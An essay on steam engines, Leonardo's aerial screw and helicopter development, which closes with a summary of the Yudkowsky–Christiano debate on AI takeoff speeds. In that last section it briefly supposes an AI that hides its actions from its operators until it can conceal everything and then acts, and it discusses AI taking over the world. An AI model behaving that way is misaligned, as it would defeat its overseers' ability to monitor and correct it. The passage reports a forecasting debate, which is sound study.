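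The fountain is good evidence that people could raise water by cooling a vessel without Torricelli's theory. The evidence about steam is less clear, because Kalthoff began before Torricelli's experiment but left no full description, and François's description came nine years after it. Still, nobody needed a theory of air pressure to make François's device work, and Savery's pump added little to it beyond a pushing stroke like de Ayanz's. Someone could probably have built Savery's pump without the new physics.

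Newcomen's engine may have depended on knowledge of air pressure. Few people would make a large piston and cylinder unless they expected the air to push on the piston with great force, and Guericke had shown publicly that it would. Anyone who knew the pressure of the air could also work out how wide a piston had to be for a given load. But nobody knows whether Newcomen had read Papin, and someone who knew Savery's pump might have arrived at a piston by trial and error. According to Forrester's *The Invention of the Steam Engine*, the historian Aubrey Burstall thought that someone else would very soon have built the engine if Newcomen had not, and that Papin had failed only because he was not a practical mechanic. If Burstall was right, several people were close to building the engine by 1700, perhaps because of the physics, the demand from mines or both.

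Newcomen's engine probably came earlier because of the science of air pressure, but most of the improvements over the next 130 years did not need the science of heat. The French engineer Sadi Carnot published the basic theory of heat engines in 1824, but steam engineers took almost no notice. By the time other scientists reconciled his theory with the conservation of energy, around 1850, the best engines already burned less than a tenth as much coal as the early ones for the same work.

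### Cheap coal and flooded mines

In Allen's view, the physics was necessary but doesn't explain why the engine was British, since the leading scientists were Italian, German and French. He argues that turning the idea into a machine took years of costly work, which could pay only in Britain. Britain had the largest mining industry in Europe, mostly because of coal, and its mines needed draining. A coal mine could also run an engine on coal it could not sell. Even there, Allen says, the first machines barely covered their costs.

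The engine's fuel consumption makes this plausible. Allen estimates that an early Newcomen engine, in 1727, burned 44 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (one horsepower for one hour). At that rate, a 5.5-horsepower engine running day and night would burn about 2.6 tons of coal a day. By Smeaton's estimate of a real horse's power, it would replace eight horses working at the same time. The engine was good value where it could burn coal that couldn't be sold, but poor value at the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal came by sea from Wales.

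The pattern of adoption also suggests that coal mattered. Belgium had the largest coal industry on the Continent and the most engines after Britain. Elsewhere, people knew about the Newcomen engine and could have bought parts and hired English mechanics, but few did.

Cheap coal may not be the whole explanation. Nuvolari cites the historian Graham Hollister-Short, who found that by 1600 miners in central Europe could drain mines 700 or 800 feet deep with water-powered machinery. Britain had failed to adopt these machines and was 100 to 150 years behind. If so, steam spread quickly in Britain partly because it had little competition. Another historian, John Harris, thinks the gap was smaller and that many British mines were in the wrong places for water power.

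Either explanation makes a Roman steam engine unlikely, even though Hero had described machines that used both the push of heated air and the suction of cooling air. *What if they gave an industrial revolution and nobody came*, The Roots of Progress's review of Allen's work, begins with a time traveller who offers plans for a steam engine to an ancient emperor. The emperor turns them down because his best craftsmen would need years to build the engine, the iron would be more useful as weapons, and the engine would burn enormous amounts of fuel.

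The details support the emperor. Newcomen's cylinder makers used skills that gun-founders had developed for casting and boring cannon, and Rome had no cannon. It also had no industry of deep, flooded coal mines. A 5.5-horsepower engine fuelled with dry wood would have burned more than four tons a day. The Romans could more easily have made a small Savery pump to raise water 9 metres, but their miners could already do that with wheels and human labour.

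### Watt's condenser and rotary motion

For 50 years after the 1720s, engineers improved Newcomen's engine without changing how it worked. They replaced brass cylinders and copper boilers with cheaper iron ones and made the cylinders bigger. A larger cylinder needed different proportions in the boiler, pipes and valves, so they could not simply scale up the whole engine. Mårten Triewald, a Swede who had put up several engines in north-east England, built one with a 36-inch cylinder at a Swedish mine in 1728. It kept breaking down because its parts were badly proportioned, and the owners dismantled it in 1734. According to The Hopkin Thomas Project's *The Steam Engine*, it was also not obvious in 1712 that a boiler's output depends on the area the fire heats, and the makers assumed they only had to boil more water.

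Smeaton then improved the engine by building an experimental one and testing changes to one part at a time. In 1774 he replaced an old engine at Long Benton colliery, near Newcastle. The work done per bushel of coal, which engineers called the engine's "duty", rose from 4.6 million to 9.1 million foot-pounds, according to Grace's Guide's *Long Benton Colliery*. A bushel of coal weighed 84 pounds in Newcastle and 94 in Cornwall.

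James Watt, an instrument maker in Glasgow, also began with small changes. In the 1760s he was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine and wanted it to use less fuel. He tried a wooden cylinder, and he measured out exactly enough cold water to condense the steam. But no adjustment could remove the conflict between saving fuel, which required a hot cylinder, and giving full power, which required a cold one. A cold cylinder wasted fuel because it condensed the next charge of steam before the steam could be used. A hot cylinder reduced power because water boils at a low temperature in a vacuum, so some of the water sprayed in to condense the steam turned into steam itself and spoiled the vacuum.

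In 1765, Watt solved this by condensing the steam in a second vessel, the condenser, which could stay cold while the cylinder stayed hot. A pump removed the water and air that collected in the condenser. He also closed the top of the cylinder and let steam, rather than air, push the piston down. The steam was only slightly above atmospheric pressure, so the engine still depended on the vacuum on the other side of the piston.

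Watt did not have full-size engines working until 1776. They needed more accurate cylinders and valves than Newcomen's, and his first backer, John Roebuck, went bankrupt in 1773. In 1774 the ironmaster John Wilkinson developed a machine that could bore a cylinder accurately. People often call this machine essential to Watt's success, but Nuvolari quotes the economist Frederic Scherer, who thought the engine could have had at least moderate success without it. Watt could have sealed his piston with water, as Newcomen did, and accepted some loss of heat.

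Watt's early engines had a duty of about 18 million and his later ones about 26 million, compared with 9.45 million for Smeaton's best. That improvement made steam engines worth buying in Cornwall, where Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton charged mines a third of the money the engines saved them on coal.

Boulton saw that Cornwall's demand for engines would not last, and in 1781 he wrote to Watt that people in the big towns were "Steam Mill Mad". A pumping engine's piston moved too unevenly to drive machinery directly, so factory owners who wanted steam power used an engine to pump water over a waterwheel, which lost energy at both steps. To drive a shaft directly, Watt needed several more inventions, some of which created the need for others. James Pickard had already patented the crank for steam engines, so Watt used a pair of gears instead. He admitted steam to both sides of the piston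 in turn, which gave a steadier motion and about twice the power from the same cylinder. But the piston now had to push the beam as well as pull it, which the chain connecting them could not do, so Watt replaced the chain with rigid links that kept the piston rod moving in a straight line. He then borrowed the spinning-ball governor from windmills to control the speed. By 1800 Boulton and Watt had built 496 engines, and 62% of them produced rotary motion.

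### High pressure and the Cornish engines

Watt disliked high-pressure steam because he feared that exploding boilers would turn people against steam power. His patent, which Parliament had extended to 1800, was so broad that it discouraged other people's improvements. In 1781 Jonathan Hornblower patented an engine that used the same steam in two cylinders, one after the other. It burned about as little coal as Watt's, but Boulton and Watt obstructed its development.

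When Watt's patent expired, Richard Trevithick, a Cornish engineer, built small engines that used steam at about 25 pounds per square inch and released it into the open air. The pressure of the steam now did the work, and the engines had no condenser, air pump or heavy beam. They burned about 25% more coal than Watt's, but they were cheap, and compact enough for a locomotive to carry.

In 1812 Trevithick combined high pressure with Watt's condenser to make the first engine of what became the Cornish type. Steam at up to about 40 pounds per square inch entered the cylinder for a small part of the stroke, sometimes only a tenth. The valve then closed and the steam finished the stroke by expanding, so each charge of steam did more work before it went to the condenser.

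Carnot's theory explains the advantage of high pressure. No engine can turn more than (*T*₁ − *T*₀)/*T*₁ of its heat into work, where *T*₁ is the temperature of the steam and *T*₀ that of the condenser, both measured from absolute zero. With the condenser at 40°C, the maximum is 16% for steam at 100°C and 25% for steam at 142°C, the temperature at which water boils at 40 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. The Cornish engineers did not know this. They thought pressure drove the engine, much as water drives a wheel, and found the gains by trial and error.

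Steam engines also needed stronger boilers. Trevithick's design of around 1811 was a long cylinder with the fire in a tube through the middle. It could hold the steam pressure that Cornish engines commonly used, 40 pounds per square inch, but at around 50 pounds the tube tended to collapse. In 1844 the engineers William Fairbairn and John Hetherington made a small change to the design, replacing the single tube with two smaller ones, and the boiler could then withstand up to 300 pounds.

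Hardly any of the other improvements in Cornwall have a famous inventor. Nuvolari (2001), in *Collective Invention during the British Industrial Revolution*, uses the district as an example of collective invention, in which competing firms share the design and performance of their equipment. In 1811 a group of mine managers started a monthly report on the design and duty of each engine. They appointed Joel Lean, a respected manager, to run it, and *Lean's Engine Reporter* continued until 1904. Trevithick did not patent his 1812 engine, so anyone could copy it. Between 1750 and 1852, Cornish engineers took out only 14 of Britain's 873 patents on steam engine improvements, although they were probably the most active group in the field.

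Investors and engineers had good reasons to share information about their engines. Investors usually held stakes in several mines, so they gained when engines improved across the district. Mines hired engineers for one job at a time, and a good entry in the *Reporter* brought an engineer more work. Designers had no reliable theory, so records of other people's engines were their best guide.

The engineer William Pole wrote in 1844 that since 1821 the average duty had risen from 28 million to more than 50 million, and the best from 47 million to more than 100 million. He found it hard to say exactly when the improvements had been made, or by whom. To convert duty into pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the table divides 170 by the duty in millions, a rule Nuvolari takes from the historian Nick von Tunzelmann. The 1727 row uses the same rule in reverse to calculate duty from Allen's coal figure.

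| Pumping engine | Duty (millions of foot-pounds per bushel) | Coal per horsepower-hour (pounds) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early Newcomen, 1727 | 3.9 | 44 |
| Average Newcomen, 1769 | 5.6 | 30 |
| Newcomen improved by Smeaton, 1772 | 9.5 | 18 |
| Watt, early engines | 18 | 9.4 |
| Watt, mature design | 26 | 6.5 |
| Average Cornish, 1821 | 28 | 6.1 |
| Average Cornish, early 1840s | over 50 | under 3.4 |
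| Best Cornish, early 1840s | over 100 | under 1.7 |

Allen gives 3 pounds for 1847, about a fifteenth of the 1727 figure. He argues that at that level the price of coal hardly mattered any more, and the engine would be profitable almost anywhere in the world.

It is hard to tell how much of the Cornish improvement came from sharing information. Watt's patent expired in 1800, but the mines neglected their engines and progress stalled until 1811, which suggests that the end of the patent was not enough. However, the *Reporter* and Trevithick's high-pressure engine arrived within about a year of each other, and the fastest improvement came during a copper-mining boom, when the mines were buying many new engines. Sharing probably helped engineers make the most of high pressure, but the two effects can't be separated using records from one district.

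The lack of theory may also have held the Cornish engineers back. Arthur Woolf, Trevithick's main rival in Cornwall, used high-pressure steam in two cylinders, as Hornblower had done at low pressure. In a comparison at the mines in 1825, a new engine of Woolf's type and a single-cylinder engine both reached a duty of about 42 million. The single-cylinder engine won because it was cheaper to build and maintain. Using two cylinders saves fuel only above about 60 or 70 pounds per square inch, and Cornish engines never went beyond 60. From the 1850s, when engineers had the theory and better boilers, the two-cylinder engine became normal in steamships. Knowing the theory in 1825 would have given the Cornish engineers a reason to aim for higher pressures, but they would still have needed boilers that could hold them.

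### Counting the breakthroughs

One way to count is by the jobs that the parts of the engine do. Nuvolari follows the nineteenth-century engineer Robert Thurston, who saw the engine's early history as a gradual separation of these jobs. Papin's single cylinder was the boiler, the working cylinder and the condenser. Newcomen moved the boiler into its own vessel, as Savery had done in his pump, and Watt did the same with the condenser. If we add the two later changes that did most to widen the engine's use, there were five main advances:

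- condensing steam under a piston;
- making the steam in a separate boiler, so that the engine could run continuously;
- condensing the steam in a separate vessel;
- turning a shaft smoothly;
- using high-pressure steam.

The other way is to count individual improvements to the machine and to the methods of making it. Nuvolari lists about 70 of these by decade from 1700 to 1860, from Savery's pump and the cast-iron cylinder to a riveting machine for boilers. That total overstates how many advances the engine needed. A few entries appear twice, some were dead ends, and others were substitutes for each other, such as the crank and Watt's gears. But the list of five leaves out parts the engine could hardly have done without, such as automatic valves, and it includes "turning a shaft smoothly" as one advance, although Watt needed at least four inventions to do it.

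The list of five is closer to what people usually mean by breakthroughs. Watt's condenser clearly belongs on it, because he had tried to save fuel by adjusting the old design and learned why that could not work. Smeaton's improvements do not belong, because he made them by refining Newcomen's design, but their effect was nearly as large. Coal use fell by a factor of about 15 between 1727 and 1847. In proportional terms, the step from Smeaton's engine to Watt's first ones accounts for about a quarter of that fall, and the step from the average Newcomen engine to Smeaton's for about a fifth.

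On either count, the engine still lacked most of the advances when it began to sell. Newcomen had two of the five in 1712, and only nine of Nuvolari's about 70 entries date from before 1720. Yet at least 100 Newcomen engines were in use across Europe by 1729, according to National Museums Scotland's *The Newcomen engine and its role in Britain’s industrial revolution*.

Nearly all of these engines pumped water, and most of the buyers had cheap coal. Each later advance brought in customers for whom the earlier engine had been a poor buy. Watt's condenser brought in Cornish mines, rotary motion brought in mills, and high pressure brought in users who had no room for a beam and a condenser. The lack of a condenser could be reason enough for a Cornish mine owner in 1720 not to buy an engine, but it mattered so little to a colliery owner that one Newcomen engine near Bristol, built between 1746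 and 1760, ran until 1900.

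## Leonardo's aerial screw: a design that waited for its parts

Unlike Newcomen's engine, Leonardo's aerial screw could not have worked. The flying machine lacked a light engine, but that was only one of the reasons.

Leonardo's drawing fills a small part of folio 83 verso in Manuscript B, a notebook now in the library of the Institut de France in Paris. A sail winds about one and a half times round a vertical mast above a round platform, narrowing towards the top. Leonardo wanted the sail made of linen, with its pores sealed with starch and its edge stiffened with wire. Four bars stick out from the mast, and most readers think four men would have pushed them. According to Museo Leonardiano's *Aerial screw*, the men would have run round on the platform. Leonardo had concluded that air has thickness and can be compressed, so he expected the screw to bore upwards through it.

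Leonardo wrote that if the screw was well made and turned swiftly, "it will rise high" (translation quoted by the hobbyist Hucbald ap Urp in *Proving Leonardo's Aerial Screw*, 2006). He also suggested making a small pasteboard model driven by a twisted steel wire. Some scholars think he made one as a toy or a stage prop, but Bianco-Mengotti, Baeder and colleagues know of no record that he built or tested anything (*Leonardo's Aerial Screw 500 Years Later*).

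The sail of Leonardo's aerial screw would have been nearly 10 metres across. His note gives the distance from the rim to the centre as eight braccia, an old Italian measure of about 60 centimetres, which makes the radius 4.8 metres. Some modern accounts give a smaller size. The Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's *Epilogue* gives 4.8 metres as the diameter. Leishman's *A History of Helicopter Flight* (2000) also reads the eight braccia as the diameter, but converts them to about 20 feet (6 metres), which would need an unusually long braccio. One Google Arts & Culture page correctly gives 4.8 metres as the radius, while another gives a diameter of 5 metres.

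### How much power it needed

A hovering rotor stays up by pushing air down. Suppose that air of density *ρ* passes through a rotor of area *A* at speed *v*. Momentum theory, the standard simple theory of rotors, shows that this air ends up moving at 2*v* some way below. Each second the rotor therefore gives a mass *ρAv* of air a speed of 2*v*, and the upward force, or thrust, is

*T* = 2*ρAv*².

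The power is the thrust multiplied by the speed of the air through the rotor, *Tv*. Replacing *v* with its value from the first equation gives

*P* = *T*^1.5 / √(2*ρA*).

No open rotor of that size can hover with less power unless it is close to the ground. Toy helicopters flew long before full-size ones because, by the same formula, a machine built at one-sixteenth the length with the same proportions needs only a quarter as much power per kilogram.

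If Leonardo's machine carried four men of 70 kg each and everything else weighed 100 kg, the total would be 380 kg, which weighs about 3,730 newtons. The 100 kg is a low estimate for a mast, a platform and a huge linen sail. A rotor with a radius of 4.8 metres covers 72.4 square metres, and air at sea level has a density of about 1.225 kg per cubic metre. The minimum power would be 3,730^1.5 / √(2 × 1.225 × 72.4), or about 17 kilowatts (23 horsepower). If 4.8 metres were the diameter, the minimum would be 34 kilowatts.

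A fit man can sustain about 250 watts for several minutes, so four men would supply about 1 kilowatt. With that much power, a perfect rotor of this size could hold up 57 kg, which is less than one of the men would weigh.

Real rotors use much more power than an ideal rotor would. Engineers measure this with the figure of merit, which is the ideal power divided by the power actually used. Leishman says that early helicopter rotors reached no more than 0.5. A screw's figure of merit depends heavily on its shape. University of Maryland's *Samara* (2020) reports tests that students ran on small models for a 2020 design competition. A half-turn screw 75 millimetres tall reached 0.45, but one 50 millimetres tall reached only 0.04, and a double-turn screw reached 0.075.

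At a figure of merit of 0.4, which is probably too high for Leonardo's sail, his machine would have needed about 43 kilowatts (57 horsepower). Igor Sikorsky, who built the first practical American helicopter, fitted his VS-300 of 1939 with a 75-horsepower engine (Chenault, 2026, *From Sketch to Sky*). The VS-300's rotor was about 9 metres across. So Leonardo's rotor was a sensible size for lifting people, but he had less than a fiftieth of the power needed.

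For centuries, no engine was both powerful and light enough to lift the machine. Newcomen's engine filled a building and produced about a tenth of the 57 horsepower needed. In the mid-nineteenth century, one of the lightest steam engines weighed 16 pounds per horsepower, by Leishman's figures. At that ratio, a 57-horsepower engine would have weighed about 415 kg, more than Leonardo's whole machine and its crew. The French Gnome aircraft engine, which appeared shortly before the First World War, produced 0.35 horsepower per pound. At that ratio, the engine would have weighed about 74 kg, roughly as much as one man.

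The crew would also have had trouble turning the screw fast enough. *Elico* (Sutherland, Brown and colleagues, 2020) describes a design for a one-person electric aircraft with four aerial screws, each turning 367 times a minute. A screw of the same proportions, enlarged to the size of Leonardo's and carrying 380 kg, would have to turn about 80 times a minute. Men pushing bars 1.5 metres from the mast would have to run at 12 metres per second, about the top speed of the fastest sprinters.

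### Torque, and what later inventors owed to Leonardo

More power would not have been enough, because a man who pushes a bar forwards also pushes backwards with his feet. The ground absorbs that push, but in the air it would turn the platform the opposite way to the screw. Engineers call this torque reaction, and the drawing shows nothing to counter it.

An article in The Conversation says that Leonardo is unlikely to have missed this, and that he may have wanted the men only to wind a spring, which would then turn the screw without them on board. But a spring mounted on the platform would turn the platform too. Google Arts & Culture mentions a cable that unwinds rapidly from the shaft. If people on the ground pulled the cable, the ground would absorb the reaction, but the screw would lose its drive soon after take-off.

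A toy called the Chinese top works in that last way, and it has a better claim than the drawing to be the helicopter's ancestor. It was a stick with feathers attached, which a child spun between the hands and let go. Leishman dates the earliest to about 400 BC. Around 1754 the Russian scientist Mikhail Lomonosov built a spring-driven version with two rotors on the same axis, turning in opposite directions so that their torques cancelled. The French naturalist Launoy and his mechanic, Bienvenu, flew a similar model with turkey feathers in 1783. Sir George Cayley, the Englishman who worked out the basic principles of flight, had played with a top as a boy and later made several flying models with tin rotors.

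These inventors didn't need Leonardo's drawing, which remained in manuscript for centuries. Chenault thinks Leonardo's notes probably had no direct influence on later inventors. Bianco-Mengotti and colleagues, whose lead author works for a helicopter company named after Leonardo, agree that the screw was not a direct technical ancestor of the helicopter. Sikorsky heard about Leonardo's machine from his mother when he was a boy, so it may have inspired him. But he used slender blades, whereas Leonardo's sail covered the whole circle. Thomas Edison had already found through experiments in the 1880s that a rotor hovers best if it is wide and has little blade area.

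### Six problems and who solved them

Leishman lists six problems that held back early helicopters, drawing on an account that Sikorsky wrote in 1938. Their solutions came from several industries.

| Problem | Main solutions | Who and when | Where they came from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knowing how much power a rotor needs | Momentum theory and rotor tests | William Rankine, William Froude and R. E. Froude, by 1889; first major use on helicopters in the early 1920s | Ship propellers |
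| A strong, light engine | Petrol engine | Nikolaus Otto's engine of 1876; suitable engines widely available by the mid-1920s | Workshops, cars and aeroplanes |
| Structural weight | Aluminium | On sale from about 1890; common in aircraft by 1920 | Metalworking and aeroplanes |
| Torque reaction | Two rotors turning in opposite directions, or a tail rotor | Lomonosov's model, about 1754; Wilhelm von Achenbach's tail-rotor model, 1874; Sikorsky's full-size machines, 1939 to 1942 | Helicopter inventors |
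| Stability and control | Hinged blades, and blades that change angle as they turn | Juan de la Cierva's hinges, 1923; Gaetano Crocco's patent on changing the angle, 1906 | Autogiros and helicopters |
| Vibration | More hinges and a better understanding of rotors | Many engineers, from the 1920s onwards | Autogiros and helicopters |

The first attempts at helicopter flight with a person aboard came soon after petrol engines became light enough. In 1907 Paul Cornu, a French bicycle maker, reportedly rose off the ground for a few seconds in a two-rotor machine with a 24-horsepower engine. Leishman says that nobody has satisfactorily verified this, and that the machine was hardly powerful enough to hover away from the ground. The same year, the brothers Louis and Jacques Breguet built a four-rotor machine with 40 horsepower. It reportedly lifted a pilot briefly, but photographs show several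 men steadying it and perhaps helping to lift it.

By the 1920s some inventors had plenty of power but still could not make a useful helicopter. Louis Brennan's machine, which flew in England between 1922 and 1925, had a 230-horsepower engine, three times as powerful as the one Sikorsky later used. It flew only at low altitude and crashed on its seventh outdoor flight. In 1922 George de Bothezat's four-rotor machine made many low, slow flights for the US Army, which then cancelled the expensive project. Étienne Oehmichen, who worked for the French carmaker Peugeot, won a prize in 1924 for flying a one-kilometre circuit. The flight took 7 minutes and 40 seconds, an average speed of about 8 kilometres an hour.

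Forward flight was especially difficult because the two sides of a rotor meet the air at different speeds. If the blade tips move at 150 metres per second and the machine flies forward at 30, the tip meets the air at 180 metres per second on the side where the blade moves forward, and at 120 on the other. Lift rises with the square of speed, so the lift near the tip is 2.25 times as great on the faster side, and the machine tends to roll over.

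Juan de la Cierva, a Spanish engineer, solved this for a different aircraft, the autogiro. An ordinary propeller pulls an autogiro forward, and the air flowing past keeps its unpowered rotor spinning. The engine does not drive the rotor in flight, so there is no torque problem, but the aircraft cannot hover. Cierva hinged each blade so that it could move up and down. A blade with too much lift rises, and as it rises it meets the air at a shallower angle, which reduces its lift. On the other side the blade falls and gains lift. Charles Renard had suggested hinges in 1904 and Louis Breguet had patented the idea in 1908, but Cierva was the first to make it work, in January 1923. He later added a second hinge that let the blades swing slightly backwards and forwards, which relieved the stress at their roots.

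The pilot also needed a way to steer. With cyclic pitch, each blade changes its angle at the same point in every turn, so the rotor produces more lift on one side than the other and the pilot can tilt the rotor. Raúl Pescara, an Argentinian working in Spain and France, used cyclic pitch on his helicopters in the early 1920s, though most of his flights ended in damage or serious crashes.

Unlike these helicopters, autogiros were useful enough to sell. They could land in small spaces, and companies in Britain, the United States and Germany bought licences to build them. Heinrich Focke learned about rotors as one of the German licensees, then designed the Fa-61, a helicopter with two rotors side by side. He took the fuselage from a training aeroplane and the rotor parts from Cierva's company. In 1936 it became the first helicopter to fly under full control, and it could land safely without engine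 power by letting the air turn its rotors as it came down. A Breguet machine with two rotors on one axis had already flown in 1935, and later stayed up for 62 minutes.

Sikorsky's VS-300 at first had one main rotor and three small ones at the tail. It could hover and fly sideways or backwards, but could not easily fly forwards. As it picked up speed, air from the main rotor blew down onto two of the tail rotors and destroyed their lift. Sikorsky removed those two, used cyclic pitch on the main rotor instead, and kept the third to counter the main rotor's torque. Most helicopters still have this layout. His two-seat R-4 first flew in 1942 and went into production, and many pilots trained on it.

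The helicopter was close to all-or-nothing, since hardly anyone had a use for one until the late 1930s, but most of its parts were useful elsewhere much earlier. People improved engines for cars and aeroplanes, and Cierva could develop hinged blades in an aircraft that made money without hovering. Helicopter inventors still had to work out for themselves how to combine these parts with a powered rotor, which took more than ten years after suitable engines became widely available.

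### Whether each part was really required

Sikorsky's solutions were among several possible ones. In 2022 the University of Maryland unveiled Crimson Spin, a small electric drone that flies on four aerial screws. It shows that an aerial screw can fly with enough power and a better shape, although Hucbald ap Urp had concluded in 2006 that one never could, because his canvas model wobbled and fell to the floor.

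The students who designed Elico, from which the drone developed, cut Leonardo's screw to a single turn, made it steeper and gave it a stronger taper. Their full-size design used nylon sailcloth on carbon-fibre spars, with a small weight near the top for balance. Computer simulations by Marepally, Berlin and Baeder, in *Details of Da Vinci Aerial Screw Physics, Aerodynamics and Performance*, show that air curls round the outer edge of such a screw into a vortex, which stays attached to the upper surface and sucks the screw upwards. The screw does not bore into the air, as Leonardo thought it would. The inner part of the sail adds little lift.

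It is less clear how efficient the screw is. Prete (2022), in *Revolutionary Flight Vehicle Based on Leonardo da Vinci Aerial Screw*, flight-tested screws six inches across and reported that they used more power than ordinary blades. But in simulations by Prakhar, Seo and Mittal (2025), in *Aerodynamics and Aeroacoustics of da Vinci's Aerial Screw*, a screw used 42% less power than a two-bladed rotor with the same lift. Their comparison rotor had flat blades, which are worse than properly shaped ones, and they simulated much smaller or slower rotors than real drones use, so Prete's result is the better guide to a practical aircraft. Slender blades are probably an improvement on the screw, but a machine can fly without them.

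The drone also doesn't need Cierva's hinges or cyclic pitch. Its four screws cancel each other's torque, and it steers by speeding up some motors and slowing down others. De Bothezat had four rotors in 1922, but he had to control them by changing the angles of the blades. Electric motors that respond almost instantly, and computers that adjust them many times a second, replaced that machinery. All six problems on Leishman's list still needed solving, but an inventor listing the parts of a future helicopter in 1920 would have included several that the drone lacks.

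Even the engine can be replaced by human muscle if the goal is modest enough. In June 2013 the Canadian cyclist and engineer Todd Reichert pedalled a helicopter called Atlas to a height of 3.3 metres and stayed in the air for 64 seconds. It had four rotors, each about 20 metres across, and weighed about 130 kg with him on board. In momentum theory, the ideal power for that weight and rotor area is about 800 watts. Reichert produced about 1.1 kilowatts at the start and 600 watts by the end. He could stay up on less than the ideal figure because a rotor needs less power near the ground.

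Atlas did without an engine by using very large, very light rotors. This required carbon fibre and other light materials that Leonardo lacked; he had linen, reed and wire. To hover on 1 kilowatt, even in theory, his machine would have needed a rotor with a radius of 82 metres that weighed no more than the original. Atlas was also not much use as transport, and a helicopter that is useful for transport still needs an engine.

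Some designs go unbuilt even though all their parts could be made. Between 1847 and 1849, the English mathematician Charles Babbage designed Difference Engine No. 2, a hand-cranked machine for calculating and printing mathematical tables. He never built it. In 1991, the Science Museum in London completed the calculating section, which has about 4,000 parts, and it worked. The builders corrected a few mistakes in the drawings and used modern machine tools, but made the parts no more precisely than Babbage's craftsmen could have.

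This is strong evidence that the precision was available in the 1840s, but weaker evidence that anyone could have afforded it, since modern tools make thousands of matching parts far more cheaply. Babbage was held back more by a lack of money and buyers than by a missing invention. The British government had already spent about £17,500 on his first engine, which he left unfinished after a quarrel with his engineer, and it would not pay for another. Georg and Edvard Scheutz, a father and son in Stockholm, read about his first design and had a simpler machine working by 1853, but only two customers bought one.

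Leonardo's notebooks contain a similar case, a pyramid-shaped parachute that needed only cloth, poles and rope. In 2000 the British skydiver Adrian Nicholas jumped from about 3,000 metres with a canvas and wood copy, and it carried him down smoothly. He switched to a modern parachute before landing because the heavy frame might have fallen on him. Chenault says that the gears in Leonardo's armoured car would have turned the front and back wheels in opposite directions, and that the car was too heavy for its eight men to move. A mechanic could have corrected the gears quickly, but moving the car would have required an engine.

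An unbuilt design shows its designer's goal but not how many parts are missing. Someone looking through these drawings in 1500 could have seen that Leonardo wanted to fly, to fall safely and to protect soldiers, but not that the parachute was nearly ready and the aerial screw was more than four centuries away.

Even people who spent years on helicopters underestimated how many problems they had to solve. When Cayley published a design for a large vertical-flight machine in 1843, the obvious obstacle was the weight of steam engines. After Sikorsky's first two helicopters failed in Russia around 1910, he decided to wait for better engines, lighter materials and experienced mechanics. His list did not include a way to control a helicopter in forward flight. He wrote about the full set of problems in 1938, two years after Focke's helicopter first flew.

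## Whether an AI with one missing part would do almost nothing

Newcomen's engine made money with only two of the steam engine's five main advances, while the helicopter was of little use until engineers solved nearly all its problems. In September 2021, Yudkowsky and Christiano in effect argued about whether an AGI with one part missing would also be of little use. They started from Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky criticised section by section. Over the next ten days, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, joined in.

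### Christiano's argument and Yudkowsky's objections

Christiano argues that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, which would also transform the world and provide nearly as much economic growth and military power. If a company could raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, someone could have spent half as much six months earlier on an AI that only transformed it, and made huge profits in the meantime. The world economy should therefore speed up well before the most powerful AI arrives.

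Yudkowsky accepts the premise but thinks very little follows from it. Physicists built the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942. An hour before it could sustain a chain reaction, it was a slightly worse reactor, and it produced almost no power. His example of how much a few last insights can add is AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. AlphaGo added only a little new technology to what other AI systems already used, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

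Greater ability may also have no effect until it passes some threshold in the outside world. An AI that can hide 95% of what it does will wait, because its operators would catch it, but an AI that can hide everything can act. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval still takes much longer than either. When Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky continued the argument a week later, Yudkowsky added the example of a car that drives itself well in 99% of road situations, which he thought had almost no economic value. Christiano and Cotra thought he was looking at the wrong industries. They expected AI to first speed up manufacturing, computer hardware and software research, where regulators have less power to stop it than in housing or medicine.

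Yudkowsky's other objection is about feedback. In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads on average to a certain number of neutrons in the next generation. If that number is 0.999, the reaction dies away, and after 10,000 generations about one neutron is left for every 22,000 at the start. If it is 1.001, the number of neutrons grows about 22,000-fold over the same number of generations. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that improves its own design could behave like this, so that a tiny improvement turns fading progress into explosive progress.

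Christiano rejects that model. He expects AI to take over the work of improving AI when it can do that work about as fast as people can, because if it were much faster, it would have taken over earlier. AI output might double in a year while people do the work, then in six months, then in three. If the doubling time kept halving, all the doublings after the year-long ones would fit within one more year. So Christiano's "gradual" takeoff would still be extremely fast by ordinary standards.

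The two did find a precise point of disagreement, which was how quickly progress in AI would shorten the time an AI needs to improve itself, without human help, to a level far beyond people. They agreed that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours. Christiano guessed that the time needed might halve each year. Going from two years to two hours takes about 13 halvings, so the two-year AI would appear about 13 years earlier and would finish long before the two-hour AI could exist. Yudkowsky thought the two-year AI might not come even two years earlier. As Cotra put it, Yudkowsky expected the time needed to drop from infinity to something fairly short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something very long and then keep falling.

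### Chimpanzees, Bitcoin and the effect of investment

Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is a comparison between chimpanzees and humans. He says chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's design but nothing like 10% of the human effect on the world. Christiano replies that usefulness jumped because evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for usefulness. AI companies do try to make their systems useful, so he expects usefulness to rise more steadily. Yudkowsky answers that the jump still shows what is possible. He argues that natural selection can add only so many genes in a few million years, so a fairly small change to an ape's brain must have been enough to make a huge range of new abilities possible.

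The comparison with chimpanzees became weaker evidence as Christiano and colleagues discussed it. Christiano thought that humans differ from chimpanzees mainly in having bigger but similar brains. Yudkowsky replied that size alone cannot explain intelligence, because elephants have brains three or four times as heavy as ours and large dinosaurs could have supported big brains more easily than apes could. Cotra pointed out that this was evidence that brain design improved somewhere between dinosaurs and humans, but not between chimpanzees and humans. Yudkowsky agreed that his view did not require a major change between chimpanzees and humans in the same way. If most of the improvements in design came earlier, the chimpanzee is a poor example of a mind with one part missing.

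He also asked where to find the company with 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value, or the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin and handled a tenth as many transactions. These examples are less convincing than the chimpanzee, because a rival with nearly the same ideas and a product that works nearly as well can still fail if customers have already gone to the leader.

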